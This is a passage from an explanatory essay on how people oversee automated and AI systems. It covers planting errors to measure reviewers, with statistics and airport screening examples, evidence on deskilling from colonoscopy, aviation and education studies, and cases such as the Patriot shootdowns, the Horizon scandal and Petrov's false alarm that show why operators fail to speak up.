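Suppose a reviewer checks 4,000 decisions a month, about half the insurance reviewer's load, and the company plants errors in 1% of them. That makes 40 planted errors. If the reviewer catches 32, the hit rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. The reviewer's true hit rate could plausibly be anything from 68% to 92%.

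This is a poor basis for decisions about individuals. If the company retrains everyone who scores below 75%, a reviewer with a steady true hit rate of 80% will fall below the line by chance in about 16% of months, and has an 88% chance of being sent for retraining at least once in a year. Most of these reviewers would score better the following month regardless of what the training taught them, so the retraining would look effective.

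Planting more errors makes the score more precise but the reviewer's job more artificial. The table uses an assumed natural error rate of one in a thousand decisions, which gives four natural errors a month.

| Share of items with a planted error | Planted errors per month | Margin on an 80% hit rate | Planted share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | ±18 points | 83% |
| 1% | 40 | ±12 points | 91% |
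| 3% | 120 | ±7 points | 97% |
| 6% | 240 | ±5 points | 98% |

Even when errors are planted at a rate of 1%, ten of every eleven errors the reviewer sees are planted. A company can get a better estimate without planting more by collecting data for longer or by combining reviewers' results. At 1%, six months of data narrows the margin to 5 points, and combining the results of ten similar reviewers gives a monthly team estimate with a margin of 4 points.

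Comparing reviewers with one another takes a lot of data too. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. They used 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners, split each screener's results into two halves, and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability grew with the number of projections as a standard formula predicts:

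r(new) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a score and k is how many times as much data the new score uses. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough first indication, took between 93 and 189 projections per screener, depending on the half-year. Reaching the 0.8 that specialists recommend for decisions with consequences took between 159 and 324. By the same formula, a score based on 40 projections would have had a reliability of about 0.33 to 0.50, so at least half of the variation between screeners' scores would have been due to luck.

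More projections became necessary over the years because hit rates rose and screeners' scores clustered near the top. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. But a hit rate then depends on the current image library as well as on the screener, so a drop from one year to the next might mean only that the fake images became harder to spot.

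Planted errors can also help a company estimate how many natural errors its reviewers miss. Over ten months, the reviewer in this example meets 400 planted errors and catches 320 of them, or 80%. The reviewer also finds 32 natural errors. Assuming natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were 32 / 0.8 = 40 of them, and the reviewer missed 8. But if the planted errors were easier to catch and the reviewer finds only half of the natural ones, there were 64 natural errors and the reviewer missed 32, four times the estimate.

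### Running a scheme

A score based on hits alone is easy to game, since a screener who presses the button for every bag gets 100%. Airports have trouble fixing this. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to weapons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some airports instead project images of whole bags, including some with no threat, so they can measure false alarms directly.

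An insurer can estimate a reviewer's false-alarm rate more easily. When natural errors occur in one in a thousand decisions, nearly every decision without a planted error is sound, so the share of those that the reviewer flags is close to the false-alarm rate. If that share is 10% and the reviewer catches 32 of 40 planted errors, d′ is 2.12, though uncertainty in the hit rate means it could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.7.

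Managers also have reasons to game a scheme. GAO reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize, and some used new hires or people from other agencies. The gap narrowed after headquarters started sharing the contractor's results with local managers. Someone other than the reviewer's manager should probably plant the errors and keep the records.

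A scheme can also stop running. Incompatible software kept projection off for an extended period on some new American X-ray machines, and in 2013 almost 14% of airports sent headquarters no results. An employer who relies on planted errors needs to check that the errors are still appearing.

Like staged failures, planted errors should cover every kind of mistake that matters. Wolfe's bursts used different guns and knives from those in the ordinary images and still worked, so planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues think a mixed set of weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general, but nobody has shown this for errors in text.

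Deciding how difficult to make planted errors is hard. According to GAO, the TSA may replace images that nearly everyone catches, and it reassesses frequently missed ones in case they are unrealistically hard. Both steps are sensible, but an error that most reviewers miss might be the kind that gets through in real life. An insurer should ask an expert whether a careful reviewer could have found the error with the files available, and keep it in the library if so.

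The right rate of planted errors depends on their purpose. Planting errors in 1% of decisions raises the overall prevalence of errors from 0.1% to 1.1%. After colleagues had complained, the reviewer in the first example caught 53% of errors and raised eight false alarms a day. Signal detection theory recommends that a reviewer who cares equally about planted and natural errors adjust fully to the new prevalence. If this reviewer did so, they would catch 89% of errors but raise about 70 false alarms a day. If they adjusted halfway, they would catch 74% and raise about 27 false alarms a day.

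Neither outcome is automatically an improvement. Natural errors are no more common than before, and missing a planted one harms nobody, so the company's best criterion for objecting hasn't changed. Planting errors to raise prevalence makes sense when reviewers have become too reluctant to object, perhaps because they rarely face consequences for a miss. If they already object about as often as they should, raising prevalence will cause extra false alarms, and the company may be better off planting just enough errors to measure the team's performance.

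Planted errors can change how people review even when they know the errors are being used. Screeners know about threat projection, Chen and Howe told their participants exactly why they were adding catch trials, and the feedback in Becker's experiments revealed each probe as soon as people had answered. Criteria or hit rates still changed. Employers can therefore announce a scheme and keep only the individual items secret. They should do so in any case, because reviewers would probably discover a hidden scheme and resent it.

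Disclosure also answers part of Bainbridge's objection that operators will stop trusting a computer that is made to fail. If ten errors in eleven are planted and reviewers don't know it, they will think the AI is eleven times as error-prone as it is. Telling them after each answer which errors were planted lets them keep a fair idea of the AI's record. But disclosure can also mislead. Buser and colleagues pass on a warning that screeners who meet threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was projected. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real objects.

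Maintaining reviewers' trust in their employer may be the harder problem. Planted errors test reviewers continually, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. If reviewers come to suspect that every odd decision is a planted error, they may send back anything doubtful to protect themselves. Managers have good reason to be lenient, because one month's score is weak evidence of a person's ability. They could use monthly results only to show reviewers what they missed, and wait for results from a few hundred planted errors before judging an individual.

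### Planted errors in AI output

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in AI output and paying workers for each one they correct. Data-labeling companies already do something similar, mixing in items with known answers to score their workers and give them feedback. However, there seems to be no published trial of whether planting errors in AI output helps people catch the AI's own mistakes over weeks or months. Researchers often give people wrong AI advice to see whether they notice, but this doesn't test whether planted errors improve detection.

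Realistic fakes are hard to make in text. If someone changes a payment from $4,000 to $40,000, the new figure may clash with the rest of the letter, and reviewers could learn to look for such clashes, much as screeners can learn to look for a floating gun. Reusing the AI's past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem. But the company can reuse only the mistakes that somebody caught, so its library will be short of the errors that reviewers tend to miss. The library will also go out of date when a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

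Planted errors in AI output can do real damage. A projected gun exists only on the screen, but a wrong claim decision may go out to a customer if the reviewer approves it. The company would have to keep the original decision, make sure the altered one can never be sent, and ask for a fresh check of the original, as airports do with the bag. An AI agent that carries out its own commands needs stricter precautions, because a planted instruction to delete a database must be unable to run even if the operator approves it.

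A proper trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without planted errors, then have experts recheck decisions that each group approved. The trial would have to be large. Suppose one decision in a thousand is wrong, and planted errors raise the share of natural errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 80%. Experts would have to recheck about 61,000 approved decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement. If the AI erred once in a hundred decisions, about 6,100 per group would be enough, so researchers would do better to start with a less reliable AI.

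## Clinical, aviation and workplace studies of lost skill

If a reviewer's hit rate on planted errors falls over a year, they may have lost skill, or they may just be paying less attention. To find out whether using a system has reduced people's skill, researchers need to test them without it, both before they start using it and after a period of use. Researchers also need a comparison group of similar people who never had the system, because performance can change for other reasons, such as harder cases or a heavier workload.

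Someone who has worked with AI since their first day may never have learned to work without it. Comparing their scores over time won't reveal this, because a skill they never had can't decline. Researchers have to compare them with beginners who learned without AI.

### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

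Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and, as part of a trial, used it only on some days. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

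Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they had it and after they gave it up. They found no significant loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Existing records | Planned trial in three phases |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
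| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI use at the time of the later test | Still in use on other days | Ended |
| Comparison group without AI | None | None |
| Experienced doctors' detection rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

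These results conflict less than they seem to. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of finding a growth fell. The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both results are compatible with a true value of 0.8, which would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%. Comparing the two odds ratios directly gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the difference.

The Norwegian trial's results make a 6-point fall among experienced doctors unlikely, but the trial was too small to show that a fall of 3 or 4 points was also unlikely. Its evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

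The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before, but about as many advanced adenomas per examination. If they mostly missed small growths, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimeters would show less of the loss. But the Polish figures include only about 90 advanced adenomas, so chance could have hidden a decline in those too.

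Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but their experienced doctors were a poor test of it, because these doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it and so may never have come to rely on it.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the Polish decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Even with the AI switched on, detection was 25.3%, lower than before the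 AI arrived, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance.

The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the decline. Rates also fell most at the centers where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which people who have an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few.

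Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Nearly half of the later examinations took place without AI, so the doctors were still getting plenty of unaided practice. Under those conditions, doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a failure of attention, and feedback on what they were missing might help more than extra practice.

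A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline over a longer period at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection rates in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

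Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely, but a moderate or temporary loss remains possible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

A study with a proper comparison group would have to be much larger. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 examinations before and 820 after. If researchers add a group of doctors who never use AI, they have to compare two changes, each with its own random error. They would then need about 1,700 examinations before and 1,700 after in each group, or 6,800 in all, and more if doctors differ in how they respond to AI.

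### What pilots forget

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. Only two said they ever practiced flying without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they strayed substantially from an assigned speed or altitude in only 12 of 96 cases, compared with 5 of 96 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant.

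The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. None practiced navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

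The researchers also created three instrument faults and disabled the system that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third did not look at the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve followed the lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, many students opened the right readings but failed to notice what they showed. An employer who trains operators only to spot that something is wrong may be neglecting the harder part of the job.

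The pattern matches an older study that Casner and colleagues describe. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees retained their hand-eye skills well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues, by contrast, tested their airline pilots only once, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. The pilots also had a copilot who had been told not to point out problems, and a normal crew might have done better.

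Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, the researchers asked 16 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The errors could also reflect either skills eroded by years of daydreaming or inattention on the day of the test.

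### Air France 447

In the simulated airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 pilots trusted the false reading until the stall warning signaled that the wings were close to losing lift. A similar failure occurred on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

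French investigators found that the engines and controls had worked normally throughout. The copilots realized they had lost their airspeed readings and said so, but neither called for the procedure for that failure. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there.

This suggests that the copilots had never acquired the skill they needed, rather than lost it through automation. Occasional hand-flying on ordinary approaches might not have taught them to recover from a stall at high altitude. The investigators recommended regular exercises in high-altitude stall recovery.

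The inquiry cannot show how much such training would have helped, because several other things went wrong. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed became very low, although the aircraft was still stalled. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, and may have led the copilots to believe they were doing the right thing. In the simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they were in an experiment and had less reason to panic.

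### People who learn with AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how quickly or how often.

Beginners are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school math students. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarizes the results. Some students practiced with a chatbot that could give them the answers, others with a tutor program that encouraged them to work through the problems, and the rest without AI.

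| Type of practice | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful. The tutor program seems to have avoided the harm, but even students who did more than twice as well in practice did not do reliably better on the exam.

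Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, found something similar with 52 software engineers learning to use an unfamiliar code library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the engineers with the assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz, against 67% for the others. The assistant group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The study was small and the quiz covered a single task, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

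AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement.

Tsipursky suggests that agents learn because they adapt the suggestions and see how customers react, while students who copy an answer skip the practice. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. The results may also differ because a good reply is easy to imitate, whereas a student who has seen the answer to one equation still has to solve the next.

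The insurance company may therefore face different problems with different reviewers. Someone who handled claims for ten years before the AI was introduced has a skill to maintain. A new hire who has only approved AI-written decisions might look equally competent until they have to explain why one is wrong. The company would find this gap by testing new hires on claims without the AI, but not by comparing their error rates before and after a software update.

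### Brain recordings and surveys

Some widely discussed evidence does not measure skill. Zhou mentions a study in which people wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Those who used ChatGPT showed the lowest engagement, but people can be expected to do less mental work when a machine does some of it for them. To find out whether they had lost skill, researchers would need to score what they later wrote without help and compare it with the work of people who had never used ChatGPT.

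Surveys have a similar limitation. Lenharo cites one in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a hospital executive says that everyone is uncomfortable when the AI is not there. That discomfort doesn't show whether they have lost skill, because people can feel uncomfortable with their abilities intact or lose ability without noticing. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), a doctor suggests that AI may nevertheless be harming trainees. Both claims may be right, but one doctor's experience can't show how trainees would have developed without AI.

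### Practice without the system

The obvious remedy, having people do the work without the system from time to time, is unproven. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Aviation has the most experience with rules about practice. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots are allowed to fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for instrument flying, which demands more thought. Such limits don't guarantee that a skill stays intact, since Mengelkoch and colleagues found a significant loss after four months.

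How long people retain a skill varies between tasks, so there is no general answer to how much practice an operator needs. In a 2011 study in the British Journal of Anaesthesia, people retained a complex procedure for at least a year after a single session on a realistic simulator. An employer could test operators at different intervals, for example after one, three and six months without practice, and schedule the next session before their scores drop too far.

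Practice also has to cover what the operator would have to do alone. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps their instrument scanning sharp, because the display still shows them how to steer. Pilots who reported practicing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than pilots who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. This resembles the narrow effect of staged failures in the Berlin simulator.

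Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice cognitive skills more often, in flight or in recurrent training, and cite evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can help. That would make practice cheap, since pilots don't need a full-motion simulator to rehearse working out where an aircraft is. An insurer could also provide cheap practice by having staff work through old claims.

Operators could also make their own judgment before they see the system's. Sánchez includes this in a description of well-calibrated reliance on AI, in which doctors form their own hypotheses first and then investigate any disagreement. The description is conceptual, and Sánchez presents no evidence that working this way preserves skill. Judging each case first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. If the insurance reviewer needed six minutes to decide a claim alone, ten claims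 a day would take an hour, and all 400 would take 40 hours.

When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who treats its decisions as the answer key will learn a lot about claims, but may also learn to give way whenever the two disagree. Suppose the reviewer decides 95% of claims correctly alone, the AI errs on one claim in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 5% of claims, and the reviewer will be right in only about one disagreement in 54. The company could prevent that habit by having someone settle a sample of disagreements from the policy and the claim file, without knowing which decision came from the AI.

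### Does checking require the skill to do the work?

Operators need to keep only the skills that checking requires. In Tanner, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says they no longer need that skill, because newer technology can deal with many of those complications. But operators are there for the cases the technology can't handle, so a company should find out what those cases require before it lets operators lose a skill.

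Some AI errors take more skill to catch than others. If an AI marks a harmless fold of the bowel as a growth, the doctor only has to judge that spot, but if it misses a growth, the doctor has to search the whole bowel as carefully as they would without the AI. Similarly, an insurance reviewer who could not write a decision can still check the payment against the policy limit, but to notice that the decision ignores an exception nobody mentioned, they need to know what a complete decision would have considered.

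The pilots' results fit this distinction. Almost all of them could tell that an instrument was behaving oddly, but fewer could work out what was wrong, and most made serious mistakes when they had to navigate unaided. Bainbridge predicted that operators would have to take over from the system. A company that only wants its operators to stop the system and call for help may therefore need to give them less practice than one that expects them to take over, but the people they call must still have the skill.

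In the Anthropic experiment, the engineers who did more of the work themselves were better at diagnosing errors afterward. This is the most direct evidence that doing the work helps people to check it, but it does not show that doing the work is the only way to learn to check it. The Berlin students could still diagnose faults unaided after two hours of checking an aid's diagnoses, so careful checking may be enough to maintain the skill for a while in people who already have it.

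An insurer could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. For an hour a day, one group would decide claims without the AI, another would study past errors, and the third would do its normal work. After six months, the insurer could compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many sound decisions each group rejected. If studying past errors worked as well as deciding claims, reviewers could learn to check the AI without first spending years doing the work by hand.

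## Accidents, inquiries and team experiments on speaking up

An operator can notice a wrong decision and still let it through. Students in the Berlin simulator rarely did this, but people at work have several reasons to keep quiet that the students did not have.

One is the time an objection takes. Suppose the insurance reviewer is certain that a decision is wrong, but sending it back means half an hour of forms and explanations. If the company traces one bad approval in twenty back to the reviewer, keeping quiet is easier unless getting caught would mean more than ten hours of trouble. If an objection took two minutes, objecting would be easier once getting caught meant more than 40 minutes of trouble. Output targets add to the problem, because time spent on an objection leaves less time for the day's quota.

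Another reason is blame. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for following it if it turns out to discriminate. The first risk probably weighs more in most offices, because workers who followed the software can point to it in their defense, while those who overrode it have only their own judgment.

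The system may also have official standing. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that people feel less accountable when they see an interface as a legitimate authority. The first experiment in the NASA report by Skitka gives this some support. The more strongly students felt that the aid let them offload responsibility, the more of its wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of 0.66) and the more events they missed when it didn't announce them (0.44). But the students reported these feelings after the task, so some may have been making excuses.

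*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know about it and defer to the system anyway. Neither description fits a reviewer who believes a decision is wrong but approves it to avoid trouble.

### Holding people accountable

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people rely less on an aid if they expect to justify their work. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance on simulated flight tasks made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed, which is what an insurer imposes when it holds its reviewers to a daily quota, did not have this benefit.

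*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, by contrast, that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

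Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which telling people that the final decision was theirs did not help. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain oneself to someone. The people in the hiring study had responsibility but perhaps not accountability.

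Who asks for the explanation also matters. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. A reviewer who knows that the manager wants quick approvals can satisfy them by approving. An auditor who examines a random sample of approvals and rejections would be a better audience.

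These experiments are few and short. Wilkins points out that the researcher was usually present as an authority figure and that nobody knows how long the effects last. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner, and those who expected an interview afterward played differently even without an authority figure in the room. But the game did not test whether players caught errors.

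### Does a second person help?

Skitka's report also describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the copilot watched the same displays as the pilot while doing multiplication problems. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, so a copilot who noticed an error had to tell the pilot.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect an improvement of half an event.

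The copilots may have failed to notice the errors, or noticed them and said nothing. They may also have tried less hard. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A companion study with professional pilots found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

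The student experiment also compared three kinds of instruction.

| What the experimenters told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check what the aid tells you | 3.84 |
| You must check what the aid tells you | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the first group. Most warnings in the simulator experiments worked less well, but these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the number of unannounced events they missed was not reliably lower. For half of the crews, the aid also displayed "Verify" with every instruction, but this made no difference.

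### Teaching juniors to challenge captains

Airlines have long had trouble with copilots who notice a captain's mistake and don't press the point. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, the industry developed crew resource management about 40 years before their paper, after accidents in which the crew was at fault. The training teaches captains to ask for other people's views and juniors to offer them, more firmly if the captain doesn't respond. Airlines later extended it to cabin crew and ground staff, and hospitals adopted it too.

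Speaking up does not always work. In August 2011 the first officer of a Boeing 737 approaching Resolute Bay, in northern Canada, told the captain several times that they were off course. The captain continued the approach, and the aircraft hit a hill, killing 12 people. Both pilots had taken crew resource management training, but Canadian investigators concluded that it had not given them enough practical strategies for communicating and solving problems. Many airlines now allow either pilot to call for the crew to abandon a landing, and require the other to comply.

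The evidence that the training prevents accidents is limited. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes research in which captains of more effective crews voiced more plans and asked for more information, but good captains might do this without training. In a 2001 review of 58 evaluations, Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that the training generally improved attitudes and behavior, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer. Crashes are too rare for a typical evaluation to measure.

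Shively and colleagues think the same ideas could help people work with automation. The social problem is a little different, though. A copilot who challenges a captain risks angering the captain, while an operator who challenges software might anger the manager who chose it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks incoming missiles and aircraft, and can fire by itself or wait for an operator to confirm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the decision to fire.

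The operators had the authority to hold fire but little information to justify doing so. According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the system classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the operators had about a minute to decide. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily consult anyone else. If they had held fire against a real missile, they might have died.

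The operators had some general grounds for doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an account in which operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. But the Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training emphasized rote drills over judgment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also faulted the system's displays, software and operating philosophy. A braver operator with the same minute and the same screen would still not have known the aircraft was friendly, so this case is mostly about information and training.

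More reliance on human judgment would not necessarily have helped. The US Navy gives people a larger role in its similar Aegis system, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Cummings puts much of the blame on a display that made it hard to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

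### The Post Office and Horizon

In the Horizon case, operators did object. The Post Office began introducing the accounting system in 1999 and eventually used it at about 14,000 branches. The subpostmasters who ran these branches were liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many knew they had taken nothing. The old paper accounts had given them a way to explain a discrepancy, but Horizon did not, according to TechTarget's *What is automation bias*. Kahn and colleagues report that 736 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted.

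Subpostmasters had almost no authority over the figures. The High Court found in 2019 that they could not dispute a shortfall within Horizon and had to phone a helpline. If they objected, they could lose their branch, their savings or their freedom. To keep trading, some declared that their accounts balanced when they didn't, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. From 2000, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

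People with more information and authority also had reasons to keep quiet. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that an engineer from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had known about bugs and failed to disclose them when giving expert evidence. Acting openly on the advice would have cast doubt on years of convictions. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see the advice until 2020.

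More skepticism among subpostmasters would have achieved little. They needed someone independent who could examine the underlying data, and someone to count their complaints. One subpostmaster who disputes a shortfall may be a thief, but hundreds of similar disputes after a new system is introduced are evidence about the system. An insurer that handles each reviewer's objections separately could miss the same kind of pattern.

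### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any, but he later put the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50. He could neither launch Soviet missiles nor stop others from launching them. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant. If he had dismissed a real attack as a false alarm, he would have delayed the response and could expect punishment. As it was, the army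 reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date.

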